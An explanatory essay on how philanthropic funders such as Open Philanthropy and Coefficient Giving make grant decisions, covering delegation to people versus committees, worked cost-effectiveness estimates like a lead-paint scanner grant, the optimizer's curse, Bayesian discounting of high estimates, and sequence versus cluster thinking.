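*Projects, People and Processes* (Karnofsky 2017) describes three ways a funder can delegate decisions. A donor who wants to fund research into new malaria treatments, for example, could listen to a program officer's presentation and judge the project, trust the officer's judgment without knowing the details, or set criteria and have a panel of reviewers score every proposal.

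Judging projects is the method donors can most easily feel confident in, but the donor knows less than the program officer, who knows less than the researchers. Officers tend to respond by proposing what they can easily justify, so the donor loses much of the benefit of having hired an expert.

A donor who relies on trusted people leaves the decision to those who know most, and Karnofsky thinks this gets the best results when done well. But it is very hard to tell whom to trust without working with them for a long time. Trusted people may also favor their friends. And a donor who simply picks the most impressive people will tend to pick those who have already succeeded in popular fields.

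A formal process can bring in expertise without relying on any one person. This suits government funders such as the US National Institutes of Health, which need to be seen as fair. But applicants learn to write for the criteria. Formal processes also tend to be slow, and they have trouble with good proposals that their designers didn't anticipate.

Open Philanthropy mostly trusted people, and used projects to check whether that trust was justified. Under its "50/40/10" rule, Karnofsky and Tuna wanted to understand and support the case for at least half of a program officer's grants, measured in dollars. For another 40%, they only had to see how they might agree if they knew more. The officer could spend the last 10% without convincing them, and these grants went through unless someone spotted a serious problem within 24 hours of a short email.

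Trusting one specialist also keeps the number of decision-makers small. Karnofsky argues that a compromise among many people will probably be reasonable but is unlikely to be extraordinary. An extraordinary idea may depend on years of knowledge that its supporter can't pass on in a meeting.

Suppose three reviewers score two proposals out of ten. One gets 10, 3 and 3, and the other gets 6, 6 and 6. The averages are 5.3 and 6, so a committee that funds the higher average picks the second, which no reviewer is enthusiastic about. If each point stands for the same amount of good, this is usually sensible. If the second proposal is worth 6 and the first is worth either 10 or 3, the first is the better bet only if the reviewer who gave it 10 has more than a 43% chance of being right.

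If each extra point means twice as much good, a 3 is worth 8 units, a 6 is worth 64, and a 10 is worth 1,024. The first proposal is then the better bet if the enthusiast has more than about a 5.5% chance of being right. So the case for backing a lone enthusiast depends on how much better the best projects are than the merely good ones. The scale also seems to be part of the trouble, because a committee that averaged estimates of value instead of scores would choose the first proposal too.

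Some funders average scores. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, one manager scores each application from −5 to +5, others may add scores, and the fund pays if the average passes a threshold, which was 2.9 when that piece was written. An application with scores of 5, 1 and 1 would therefore be rejected, while one with three 3s would be funded. However, the fund says it tries to be very willing to fund "weird things".

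Open Philanthropy preferred to rely on one person's judgment, but apparently that wasn't always enough. Its *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes a compromise in which a small committee set grants for some of the funder's largest grantees in the effective altruism community. Open Philanthropy admitted that it had struggled to understand these organizations well enough to oversee them properly. Each committee member divided a fixed budget among the grantees, and the funder averaged the divisions. If one of three members gave a grantee $6 million and the others gave it nothing, the grantee would get $2 million, whereas a majority vote would have left it with nothing. Open Philanthropy ended the committee in February 2022 and gave the work to two of its teams.

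Having few decision-makers doesn't always help unusual ideas. If the decision-maker is one of the two people who gave the first proposal a 3, the proposal fails immediately. Karnofsky hoped for a world in which many individuals back what excites them and the better ideas gain support over time. That works best when applicants can try several funders.

MIRI's next grant was close to the case of 10, 3 and 3. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced a grant of $3.75 million over three years, made largely because of one very positive review. A leading machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety had reviewed logical induction, MIRI's work on assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to prove. Outside reviewers hadn't seen this result in 2016. Staff were still skeptical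 of MIRI's research after considering all the advisers' opinions, but they now had a stronger reason to think it had a real chance of being extremely valuable. They were also less worried about seeming to endorse MIRI, since they had made other grants in the field by then.

This is how the method is supposed to work, but a funder that keeps consulting qualified people will eventually find an enthusiast, even for a bad idea. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's research, which made the new review more striking but also more likely to be an outlier.

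### What changed by 2025

Coefficient Giving's 2025 restatement of hits-based giving leaves out the list of rejected rules. Coefficient Giving still doesn't require consensus or conventional evidence, but it now tries to fund only grantees with clear goals and "legible outputs", meaning results that other people can recognize. If staff aren't sure what success would look like, they don't fund the project.

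The 2025 requirement rules out vague projects but allows ones that are unlikely to succeed. The contraceptive research that Katharine McCormick funded would have passed easily, since anybody could tell whether the pill worked. MIRI is a harder case because staff had trouble judging the quality of its research. Part of their argument in 2016 was that MIRI had done good in ways nobody could have predicted and might do so again, which would not meet the requirement on its own.

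The newer statement also puts more weight on track records, on the grounds that past performance predicts future results. The 2016 essay recommended backing strong leaders with few or no conditions, but it didn't call for a record of success. Considering track records probably prevents some bad grants, but it revives Karnofsky's worry about favoring people who are already successful.

Two other additions make judgment a little easier to check. Investigators forecast the odds of success and track how their forecasts turn out, which formalizes what Karnofsky had asked for in 2018. They also use the funding bar to settle decisions that are hard because of great uncertainty.

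The 2016 essay, on the other hand, included a promise that is missing from the 2025 statement: to share enough about each decision for readers to see the main pros and cons and how they might come to agree or disagree. Open Philanthropy had stopped writing about every grant in detail by 2017, and Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* says that the short pages produced for most grants ended in mid-2025. Coefficient Giving now publishes a database entry for the vast majority of grants, usually within a few months.

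## How a research grant is given an explicit estimate

Coefficient Giving no longer explains most of its grants in detail, but it has published some of its calculations. Open Philanthropy's *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* sets out estimates for four real grants, with the grantees' names changed. Two of the grants were for research, one for a trial of a tuberculosis treatment and the other for the project to validate a portable scanner for lead in paint.

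### One unit for health and income

A funder needs a common unit to compare research that improves health with research that raises incomes. Coefficient Giving uses the "Coefficient Giving dollar", or $CG, which appears in older documents as the "Open Phil dollar". One $CG is the benefit of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

A dollar does more good for a poorer person. Staff assume that wellbeing rises with the natural logarithm of income, which means that a 1% raise is worth the same to everybody. Hickman (2025), in *Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing*, gives the formula:

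value in $CG = 50,000 × ln((income + gain) ÷ income)

By this formula, giving $1 to someone who earns $500 a year is worth about $CG 100, and a 1% raise for one year is worth about $CG 500 at any income. Larger gifts are worth less per dollar. Giving that person $500 doubles their income for a year, which is worth about $CG 35,000, or about $CG 69 per dollar.

Staff measure health in disability-adjusted life years, or years of healthy life lost. These are the years people lose by dying early plus the years they spend ill, weighted by how bad the illness is. Ten years in a condition 20% as bad as death count as two lost years.

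Coefficient Giving values a healthy year at about $CG 100,000, the same as raising 200 people's incomes by 1%. Most studies find that people would give up between six months and ten years of income for an extra healthy year, a range of $CG 25,000 to $CG 500,000. The funder used $CG 50,000 until 2021, then doubled the figure, partly because of a survey in Kenya and Ghana in which poor families valued a year of life at 2.1 to 3.8 years of income. The funder, then called Open Philanthropy, said at the time that any exact figure seemed fairly arbitrary and that it preferred a round number to show that the estimate was rough.

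The value chosen for a healthy year matters less than the width of the range suggests. Doubling it doubles the estimate for every grant that only improves health, so the ranking of those grants doesn't change. It mainly changes how they compare with grants that raise incomes.

### The return and the bar

Hickman gives a simplified formula for a grant's return:

return = (benefits per year × years of benefits × chance of success) ÷ cost

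To account for counterfactual impact, staff assume that somebody would eventually have made any discovery they fund, so they count benefits only for the years by which the grant speeds it up. The default is five years, with fewer in busy fields and more in neglected ones. For benefits that might not last, such as those from a policy that the next government could reverse, staff estimate how long they will persist.

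A grant should then clear the funding bar. A healthy year is worth $CG 100,000, so a grant meets a bar of 2,000 if it produces one healthy year for every $50 spent (100,000 ÷ 2,000). It also meets that bar if it raises four people's incomes by 1% for every dollar spent.

The bar was 100 before 2019 and about 1,000 for a few years after that. Berger and Oehlsen, writing for Open Philanthropy, explained that it later rose to slightly over 2,000 because the funder's assets had fallen by about a third since the end of 2021 and its newer programs had found more good things to fund. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) lowered the bar to about 1,000, or $100 per healthy year, mainly because the funder expected much more money in future. The paper equated this to roughly 4.5 on GiveWell's scale, where GiveWell had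 already lowered its own bar from 8 to 6. An unchanged project with a return of 1,500 would therefore have missed the bar in 2025 and cleared it in late 2026.

The chance of success is just another factor in the formula, so the bar doesn't penalize long shots.

### The lead scanner, step by step

Lead exposure in childhood damages health and lowers adult earnings. The grantee planned to measure 200 to 300 painted samples with both the scanner and laboratory equipment, write a standard method, and train one government's staff to use it. The funder's staff then estimated how much lead exposure the project would prevent in low- and middle-income countries.

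1. The project has a 50% chance of validating the scanner well enough for it to become a published reference method.
2. If it does, countries with 20% of the lead burden will adopt it. Paint causes about 5% of that burden, so the scanner will affect 20% × 5% = 1% of it.
3. Licensed manufacturers account for 60% of the problem, and the scanner will lead them to cut leaded paint by 20%. Small, unlicensed producers account for the other 40%, and will cut it by 50%. The overall cut is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 50% = 32%.
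4. The expected reduction in the lead burden is 50% × 1% × 32% = 0.16%.

Staff started with 117 million babies, roughly a year's births, with an average of 5 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood. They valued removing one microgram per deciliter from one child's blood at $CG 3,900, equivalent to about two weeks of healthy life. At that rate, the whole burden is about $CG 2.3 trillion, so a 0.16% reduction is worth about $CG 3.65 billion.

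The developers of the method get 10% of the credit, because regulators and campaigners do most of the work. The grant brings the method forward by eight years, and the funder gets 80% of the developers' credit. The benefit is therefore $CG 3.65 billion × 0.1 × 8 × 0.8, or about $CG 2.3 billion. This is worth as much as 23,000 healthy years, although nobody counted actual years of illness to reach that figure. The project cost about $350,000, so the return is around 6,500, or one healthy year for every $15.

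### How wrong the estimate could be

The grant would still have cleared a bar of 2,000 if the estimate had been about 3.3 times too high, and a bar of 1,000 if it had been 6.5 times too high.

Most of the steps are multiplied together, so changing one of them changes the return in proportion. If the chance of validation is 40% instead of 50%, the return falls from 6,500 to 5,200. It falls to the bar of 2,000 only when the chance is about 15%. An investigator who is unsure whether the chance is 30% or 60% doesn't need to settle the question, because the grant clears the bar either way. Open Philanthropy says a key purpose of the exercise is to work out what would have to be true for a grant to clear the bar, so that staff can concentrate on the assumptions that could change the decision.

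Staff gave a plausible range for most of their guesses. The table shows how the return changes when one guess moves to either end of its range and the others stay the same.

| Assumption | Best guess | Range | Return at the worse end | Return at the better end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of validation | 50% | 40–75% | 5,200 | 9,800 |
| Paint's share of the lead burden | 5% | 5–20% | 6,500 | 26,000 |
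| Adopting countries' share of the burden | 20% | 10–40% | 3,300 | 13,000 |
| Licensed manufacturers' share of the problem | 60% | 40–80% | 5,300 | 7,700 |
| Cut by licensed manufacturers | 20% | 10–30% | 5,300 | 7,700 |
| Cut by unlicensed producers | 50% | 25–90% | 4,500 | 9,800 |
| Credit for developing the method | 10% | 5–20% | 3,300 | 13,000 |

No single change in the table takes the grant's return below 2,000, as Open Philanthropy pointed out, but two together can. If adoption and credit are both at the low ends of their ranges, the return is about 1,600. If every assumption is at its worse end, it is about 530, below even the lower bar. That last case is unlikely, and most of the ranges extend further toward higher returns. Paint's share, for example, is already at the bottom of its range, so staff were being cautious there. If paint causes 10% of the burden, the return doubles.

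The table omits the eight-year speed-up because staff published no range for it. Eight years is longer than the two to seven years they assume for most research grants. The return is about 4,100 with the default of five years and about 1,600 with two years. So the claim that the grant holds up under any one pessimistic guess depends on leaving out the speed-up, which is one of the most important guesses.

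The guess about unlicensed producers is also surprising, because staff expected them to cut leaded paint by more than twice as much as licensed manufacturers, even though regulators presumably find them harder to police. If both groups cut it by 20%, the return falls to about 4,100, which is still well above the bar.

Small errors can also compound if they all point the same way. The estimate multiplies seven guesses, counting the 32% cut as one, before it gets to the value of the lead burden. If each guess is a fifth too high, the estimated return is 3.6 times the true return, which falls below the bar of 2,000. Some funders guard against this by moving high estimates toward a prior, which is the return they would have expected from such a grant before doing the calculation.

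### Benefits and routes left out

The scanner might also save money for governments and charities that already test paint by more expensive methods. Staff left these savings out of the estimate because they thought the amount was tiny compared with the benefit of getting lead out of paint. The estimate also doesn't include what manufacturers would spend on changing their recipes, and including that cost would lower the return.

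A chain of steps can also miss other ways for a project to succeed. In the scanner estimate, the project achieves nothing unless the scanner becomes a published reference method. But the grant also pays to train one government's inspectors, who might keep using the scanner even if the method is never published. If an unpublished method did a fifth as much good as a published one, the expected benefit would rise by a fifth, and the return would be 7,800. Long chains tend to make projects look worse because each step adds another point at which the estimate drops to zero.

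### Steps that depend on each other

Multiplying probabilities works only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Staff did this for adoption by estimating its probability assuming the method was published. Suppose a method has a 50% chance of publication and a 20% chance of adoption overall, and no country would adopt it unpublished. The chance that both happen is 20%. Someone could easily multiply the two figures and get 10%, which counts the risk of failed publication twice.

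Quantities can also depend on each other. The scanner estimate uses average figures for how widely countries adopt the method and how much leaded paint they then remove, but both probably depend on how strong regulators are. Suppose regulators are equally likely to be weak or strong. If they are weak, adoption covers 10% of the burden and leaded paint falls by 16%. If they are strong, adoption covers 30% and leaded paint falls by 48%. The averages are still 20% and 32%, which multiply to 6.4%. But multiplying within each case and then averaging gives 8%, so the expected return is a quarter higher, at about 8,100.

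The dependence could also lower the return, because the first countries to buy scanners may already police their paint well and have less lead to remove.

### Probabilities that somebody made up

Staff have historical base rates for some steps. Hickman's example is a 50% chance that a drug in Phase 1, the first stage of testing in people, advances to Phase 2. Staff start from that figure and adjust it for the particular drug. There is no comparable record of how often national regulators adopt a new way of testing paint, so the 20% estimate is an informed opinion.

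The tuberculosis estimate was for a trial of atorvastatin, a cheap cholesterol drug, added to standard treatment. Staff expected about 5.5 million people to be on standard treatment when the research finished, and 60% of them to take atorvastatin if it worked. They assumed it would cut the death rate from 6% to 5.4%, preventing about 19,900 deaths a year. At 27 healthy years per death, the benefit would be worth $CG 54 billion a year. The trial would bring that benefit forward by one year and had a 40% chance of leading to a successful drug. All the remaining research and rollout would cost about $7 million, so the return was around 3,000.

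More than a year after making the grant, staff thought they should have estimated a chance of success closer to 30%, a speed-up of about three years, and widespread use 18 years away instead of eight. They said only that these changes would raise the return overall. If cases keep falling by 2% a year, as staff had assumed, the return rises to about 5,600.

The lower chance of success cut the return by a quarter, while the longer speed-up tripled it. Staff can eventually check their estimates of the chance of success. In a review of about 1,000 logged predictions, events they had thought about 40% likely happened about 35% of the time, an error that would lower a grant's return by an eighth. But nobody will observe how long the drug would have taken without the grant, so even a perfect forecasting record is little evidence that the speed-up estimates are accurate.

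Dividing credit among funders also takes judgment. If staff had divided the whole benefit by the trial's $320,000 cost, the return would have been about 67,000. Instead they divided by the full cost of getting the drug to patients, so that each funder gets credit in proportion to what it pays. This may give the first trial slightly too little credit, since nobody would pay for the later trials if it failed. When nobody knows what other funders spent, as often happens in policy campaigns, staff estimate their share of the credit subjectively.

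### What is easy to measure

Both projects lead to outcomes that researchers already measure, deaths in one case and blood lead in the other. Even so, staff counted only prevented deaths in the tuberculosis estimate. They left out any improvement in survivors' quality of life and the value of a new sweat test for tuberculosis that the same grant supported.

In a comment on Coefficient Giving's *How Open Phil uses back-of-the-envelope calculations for GHW* (2025), Alfredo Parra, who has written on cluster headaches, said that measuring health in healthy years misses less common conditions that cause very severe suffering. On this scale no illness can be worse than death, and a disease with few patients adds little to the total however much they suffer.

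Basic research is even harder to estimate. Nobody could have listed the beneficiaries of David Baker's protein design tools in 2017, or said how many years sooner they would benefit. A funder could make up these figures, but an investigator may find it easier to recommend a project that already has them. Coefficient Giving has tried to extend its methods to some of these cases. Its *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026) presents a simplified model for valuing policies that affect economic growth, which the simple formula can't handle. The model projects the world with and without a policy over 300 years, then works out how much cash today would make people equally well off. A forecast that long is very hard to check.

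Staff use a different unit when the benefits are several steps away. One grant went to a group that raises money for GiveWell's top charities. The group had spent $300,000 and raised $800,000, and staff took 15% off because some donors already knew about effective giving. That left about $2.27 raised for every dollar spent. Staff require at least $2, partly because a group that appears to raise slightly more than it spends might be raising less than it spends.

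### From a number to a decision

Hickman recommends making several estimates from different assumptions so staff can see which guesses deserve more research. Staff then choose a single best guess for every large grant to compare programs and track results. Occasionally they simulate the whole range of outcomes instead. They may skip the estimate for very small grants or ones that are hard to model.

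A single number can look more precise than it is. In 2021, when the bar was about 1,000, Open Philanthropy wasn't confident that the bar or its estimates were within a factor of two of the truth. It also thought its estimates were much less thorough than GiveWell's and suspected that they should face a somewhat higher bar, though it didn't have a good sense of how much higher. An error of a factor of two wouldn't have changed the decision on the scanner, but halving the tuberculosis trial's estimated return of 3,000 would have put it below its bar of 2,000.

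Staff also consider the grantee's leadership and track record, and what they might learn from the grant. The bar is less strict in practice than it sounds. Berger and Oehlsen reported that about 75% of the funder's planned 2024 spending on its own health and wellbeing programs came from budgets it had already promised to program officers. They expected senior staff to judge some individual grants to be below the bar, and thought the bar would matter most in decisions about whether to start a new program.

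The calculation also covers only people's health and incomes. Open Philanthropy's animal welfare team has its own funding threshold and its own way of weighing suffering, and the organization chose not to extend the common unit to the far future. Funders who try to quantify the value of AI safety research therefore tend to count changes in existential risk instead.

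## Why high estimates should be discounted

The lead scanner's estimated return of 6,500 was more than three times the funding bar. But a high estimate can mean that a project is good or that someone guessed too high, and funders focus on the projects with high estimates. A funder that takes those estimates at face value will, on average, get lower returns than it expects, even if its staff have no bias toward optimism.

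### The best of twenty equal grants

Suppose 20 projects would each return exactly 1,000, and staff estimate each one separately. Their estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, and about two-thirds fall within a factor of three of the truth. The highest of the 20 will usually be around 8,000, and five or six will clear a bar of 2,000, though none of the projects should. With 100 projects, the highest will usually be around 17,000.

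Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) named this effect. In its simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that much. The effect shrinks when the options really differ, because the best option then tends to have the highest estimate. If each option is one standard deviation better than the next, Smith and Winkler's 2007 *Correction* gives an average disappointment of 0.54, up from 0.22 in the original paper. The decision-maker still picks the best option 73% of the time.

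Their remedy, which Luke Muehlhauser explained in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, is to combine each estimate with a prior and rank the projects by the adjusted figures. This doesn't change the order if the projects are of the same kind and all the estimates are equally reliable. The adjustment matters when a funder compares an estimate with a fixed bar, or a well-studied project with a speculative one.

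### Karnofsky's case against literal estimates

Karnofsky made a similar argument in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He was answering donors who multiplied several rough guesses together, admitted that the result was unreliable, and used it anyway because they thought it was as likely to be too low as too high.

One of his examples compares a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to another with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the 200 reviews. BeerAdvocate, a beer-rating site, adjusted for small numbers of reviews by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, 3.66. A beer with three 5-star reviews then scored 3.97, while one with a hundred scored 4.88.

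Karnofsky also worried about how people would behave if they ignored how reliable estimates are. Someone could refuse to ruin a $1,000 suit to save a drowning child, on a wild guess that spending $1,000 on medical research would save two lives. Charities would have a strong incentive to say they ran the most promising kind of program and to publish nothing about how well they ran it.

He then applied the same reasoning to extravagant claims. Suppose we measure value in standard deviations of the prior, with the average action at zero, and somebody claims that an action is worth X. If the claim is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X, the adjusted value is X ÷ (X² + 1). This peaks at 0.5 when X is 1 and then falls, so a claim of 100 has an adjusted value of only about 0.01.

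In a GiveWell follow-up, *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, Karnofsky showed that independent checks raise this ceiling. If four equally rough estimates all agree, the adjusted value peaks at 1, when X is 2. He took this as a reason to examine a charity from many angles. More calculations help less than one might expect, because they tend to share the same data and simplifications.

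A larger claim can have a lower adjusted value only if the error grows fast enough with the claim. The philosopher Toby Ord doubted that the error should be as large as the claim itself, and suggested half the claim or its square root instead. Karnofsky correctly replied that the result still holds if the error is half the claim, because the adjusted value still peaks and then falls, just at a larger claim. But if the error is the square root of the claim, the adjusted value of a claim X is X ÷ (X + 1), which keeps rising toward 1.

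### The adjustment, worked through

Grant returns vary by factors of ten or more, so the adjustment is easier on a logarithmic scale, where each step of one is a tenfold increase, or an order of magnitude. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky's post. Let *p* be the logarithm of the prior median and *s* the standard deviation of the prior. Let *e* be the logarithm of the estimate and *t* the standard deviation of its error. If both follow bell curves on this scale, then:

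adjusted logarithm = (*p* ÷ *s*² + *e* ÷ *t*²) ÷ (1 ÷ *s*² + 1 ÷ *t*²)

adjusted variance = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ *s*² + 1 ÷ *t*²)

The adjusted figure is an average of the prior and the estimate, with more weight on whichever is less uncertain.

Suppose, for illustration, that the projects a funder investigates have a median return of 500, with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, so about two-thirds of them return between 160 and 1,600. If the error in the scanner's estimate of 6,500 is also half an order of magnitude, this prior and the estimate get equal weight. The logarithms of 500 and 6,500 are 2.70 and 3.81, which average 3.26, so the adjusted median return is about 1,800. If the error is a full order of magnitude, the prior gets four times as much weight as the estimate, and the adjusted median is about 840.

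The expected return is higher than the median because tripling a return adds more than dividing it by three subtracts. If a return is equally likely to be three times higher or three times lower than 1,800, it is either 5,400 or 600, which average 3,000. For a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the mean is the median × 10^(1.15 × variance). The adjusted variance is 0.125 with the smaller error and 0.2 with the larger one, so the mean returns are about 2,500 and 1,400.

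A funder who maximizes expected value compares the mean return with its funding bar. With the smaller error, the scanner clears a bar of 2,000, even though there is a 55% chance that its true return is below that. With the larger error, it misses that bar but would clear the bar of about 1,000 that Coefficient Giving adopted in July 2026.

At a bar of 2,000, the decision depends on whether the error is below about 0.64 of an order of magnitude, or a little over a factor of four, and it may not be. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023) estimates a net campaign in Uganda at 18 times the value of cash, with a middle range of 7 to 27. That range implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.4 orders of magnitude, for one of the best-studied programs in global health. The evidence behind the scanner's estimate was much weaker. Staff gave ranges for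 most of their guesses, and if each range had a two-in-three chance of containing the truth, independent errors would combine to almost 0.6, not counting the uncertain speed-up. So under this prior, a grant that seemed to be worth three times the bar is a close call, although staff had made some of their guesses cautiously.

Adjusting for reliability can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a better-studied project has a lower estimate than the scanner, 3,000, with an error of a fifth of an order of magnitude. Its mean adjusted return is about 2,600, compared with 1,400 for the scanner if the scanner's error is a full order of magnitude.

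### Choosing a prior for something new

The prior of 500 was made up, and the result depends heavily on it. The table shows what the same estimate of 6,500 becomes after adjustment under different assumptions, with spreads and errors in orders of magnitude.

| Prior median | Spread of prior | Error in estimate | Adjusted median | Adjusted mean | Chance that the return exceeds 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
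| 500 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1,800 | 2,500 | 45% |
| 500 | 0.5 | 1 | 840 | 1,400 | 20% |
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1,100 | 1,600 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2,500 | 3,600 | 62% |
| 500 | 1 | 0.5 | 3,900 | 6,600 | 74% |

In the last row, the funder thinks projects differ enormously, so the estimate gets most of the weight and the adjusted mean is slightly above the original 6,500. Some donors argue that they know so little about a new kind of project that their prior should be very wide, which would let them take the estimate more or less literally. Karnofsky thought this was a mistake because everyone has some experience of how much their actions usually accomplish.

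It is hard to say which experience the prior should be based on. Karnofsky asked whether the prior for a deworming charity should be the average deworming charity, the average health charity or the average charity of any kind, and pointed out that nobody had any of these figures. David Barry, a commenter on Karnofsky's post, showed that the discount also depends on how widely charities vary. He took an estimate of $100 per life saved by treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, and assumed that it described a charity in the top 5%. The typical charity would then spend about $4,500 per life saved if the middle 95% of such charities differed in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but about $260 if they differed by a factor of ten.

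A funder with a batch of proposals can use the others to help adjust each estimate. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) describes a version of Smith and Winkler's method that pulls each estimate toward a mixture of the prior and the average of all the estimates. This works for 50 proposals to treat the same disease, but less well for the first project of its kind. If every applicant in a new field relies on the same hopeful assumption, the average will also be too high.

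A prior can also be too skeptical. The researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that under a bell curve, only one charity in hundreds of billions would be seven standard deviations better than average. A donor with this prior could never accept, even in hindsight, that funding the Green Revolution did far more good than a typical donation. Karnofsky agreed that a bell curve in lives saved was unreasonable, but defended one on a logarithmic scale. Ord thought that even the logarithmic version made successes like smallpox eradication too improbable.

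The shape of the prior matters most for the highest estimates. If grant returns follow the power law that researchers fitted to startup investments, and the estimate's error is half an order of magnitude, the adjusted mean is about half the estimate, however high the estimate is. An estimate of 6,500 becomes about 3,100, and 65,000 becomes about 31,000. The bell-curve prior in the first row of the table would cut 65,000 to about 7,900. A funder looking for hits is betting that returns are closer to the power law, and a handful of past successes is too few to show whether they are.

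### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Karnofsky believed that people could rarely make these adjustments well with a formula. He used cluster thinking instead, which GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014) contrasts with sequence thinking. Sequence thinking means building a single model of a decision, making a best guess at each step, and accepting whatever conclusion follows. Cluster thinking means looking at the decision from several perspectives, such as an expected-value calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and limiting the influence of any perspective that is very uncertain.

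Karnofsky compared a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to make space colonization more likely. In his example, a sequence thinker halves the vaccine estimate twice to allow for various doubts, and cuts the space estimate by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in turn, leaving 1/8,000 of it. Space research still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times higher, which can easily happen when the benefits include everyone who might ever live on other planets. A cluster thinker counts that estimate as one weak point in favor of space research, however large it is. For this thinker, the vaccine charity wins because it seems to be the better organization, experts favor it, and similar charities have done well.

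The main argument for cluster thinking is that one bad guess can ruin a long calculation. The economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) depends on ten claims, each of which he thinks is 50–80% likely. If the true probability of just one is 1 in 100,000, the argument fails. Karnofsky also points out that successful forecasting systems usually combine several models, and that their builders would treat a component that disagreed with the rest by a factor of 10 billion as a probable coding error.

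Sequence thinking has advantages too. Other people can see each step and dispute it, and it can lead to true conclusions that conventional opinion would reject. Karnofsky admits he was at first too skeptical of several such arguments, including the case for worrying about global catastrophic risks. He thinks the world as a whole needs more sequence thinking, and recommends exploring ideas with it and making the final choice with cluster thinking.

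Robert Wiblin objected in the comments that cluster thinking can ignore how much is at stake. If the space charity already has the top score for importance and astronomers discover that the universe is 10^22 times larger than they thought, the score can't rise, so the decision stays the same. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking makes fewer mistakes but makes them where the stakes are highest, which could lower the average result. Karnofsky disagreed because he thought sequence thinking sometimes recommends plainly irrational actions, which also lower the average. Nick Beckstead worried that, under cluster thinking, a well-run, transparent opera charity might outscore an average vaccination charity.

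These objections also apply to Karnofsky's later case for hits-based giving. A limit on how much an uncertain but enormous benefit can count would have ruled out many of the long shots he praised in 2016. The 2014 essay does allow some bets on ideas that are probably flawed, if backing an idea leads people to test and improve it and doesn't get in the way of better bets.

### Does this favor judgment over calculation?

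In 2011 Karnofsky argued that his intuition drew on many kinds of experience at once, and that a prior built only from what he could name and justify might be much less accurate. He conceded that relying on intuition can be an excuse for believing what one wants to believe.

The optimizer's curse also applies to intuition. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) points out that informal thinking about where to give also involves uncertainty, possible bias and something like optimization. A program officer who backs the most exciting of 50 proposals has selected on a noisy signal, just as if they had picked the highest of 50 numerical estimates. Excitement may also be more reliable for some projects than for others. In a forum discussion of the essay, a commenter cites a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu, who showed that when reliability varies enough, the option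 that looks best is predictably the wrong choice.

With a written estimate, a funder can at least apply the discount openly. One trial found that deworming children raised their adult incomes by 10%. GiveWell counts only 13% of that effect, or about 1.3%, because nobody has replicated the result and it seems too large given the small effects on schooling. Anyone who thinks this is too harsh can change the figure. GiveWell has also found cases where it wasn't skeptical enough. It had cut its estimate of the value of bed nets by 59% in Chad to account for insecticide resistance, but by only 14% in neighboring Nigeria, and it concluded that the gap was probably mostly noise in the data.

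Written discounts can also go wrong. Noah Haber, who won a GiveWell contest for criticism of its work, proposed that GiveWell rank programs by a pessimistic figure, such as the 20th percentile of possible results. GiveWell replied that this would penalize uncertain programs twice, because it had already discounted the inputs. The second penalty can be large. In the scanner example with the smaller error, the adjusted mean return is 2,500, but the 20th percentile of the adjusted distribution is only about 900. A funder can make the same mistake with an experienced specialist, who may have toned down their enthusiasm before sharing it. The funder can't easily tell from the enthusiasm alone whether this has happened.

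Discounting each number also can't fix a model that leaves out something important, so GiveWell considers what experts think and whether it trusts a charity's managers, without always converting these judgments into the same units. GiveWell also doesn't know whether 13% is the right figure for deworming, because it will never observe the true effect.

The argument for discounting favors whichever has the smaller error, judgment or calculation, and that depends partly on how accurate experts prove to be when somebody checks. A funder can also use both, by asking a specialist for a number and treating it as another estimate. Suppose the calculation for the scanner has an error of an order of magnitude, and a specialist working independently also arrives at 6,500 with the same error. The adjusted mean rises from about 1,400 to 1,800. If a second specialist agrees, it reaches about 2,200, which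 exceeds the bar of 2,000. But if the specialists supplied the guesses that went into the calculation, their agreement adds no evidence, and the adjusted mean stays at about 1,400.

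## Worldview diversification

Even after discounting unreliable estimates, a funder can compare two grants only if both estimates use the same unit. Coefficient Giving can compare a tuberculosis trial with malaria nets because both prevent human deaths. But it also pays for campaigns to free hens from cages and for research on the risks of AI. Comparing these grants with nets means deciding how much a hen's suffering matters, or how far anyone can predictably improve the distant future, and better data may never settle either question.

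Karnofsky (*Worldview Diversification*, 2016) defended worldview diversification as an answer to this problem. The funder puts substantial money behind each worldview, or set of debatable beliefs, that it finds highly plausible, though not necessarily in equal shares.

Donors who share values can still hold different worldviews. For example, two donors might both think the welfare of future generations outweighs everything else. One funds work to prevent global catastrophes. The other thinks nobody can foresee effects that far ahead, so pays for help that does measurable good now.

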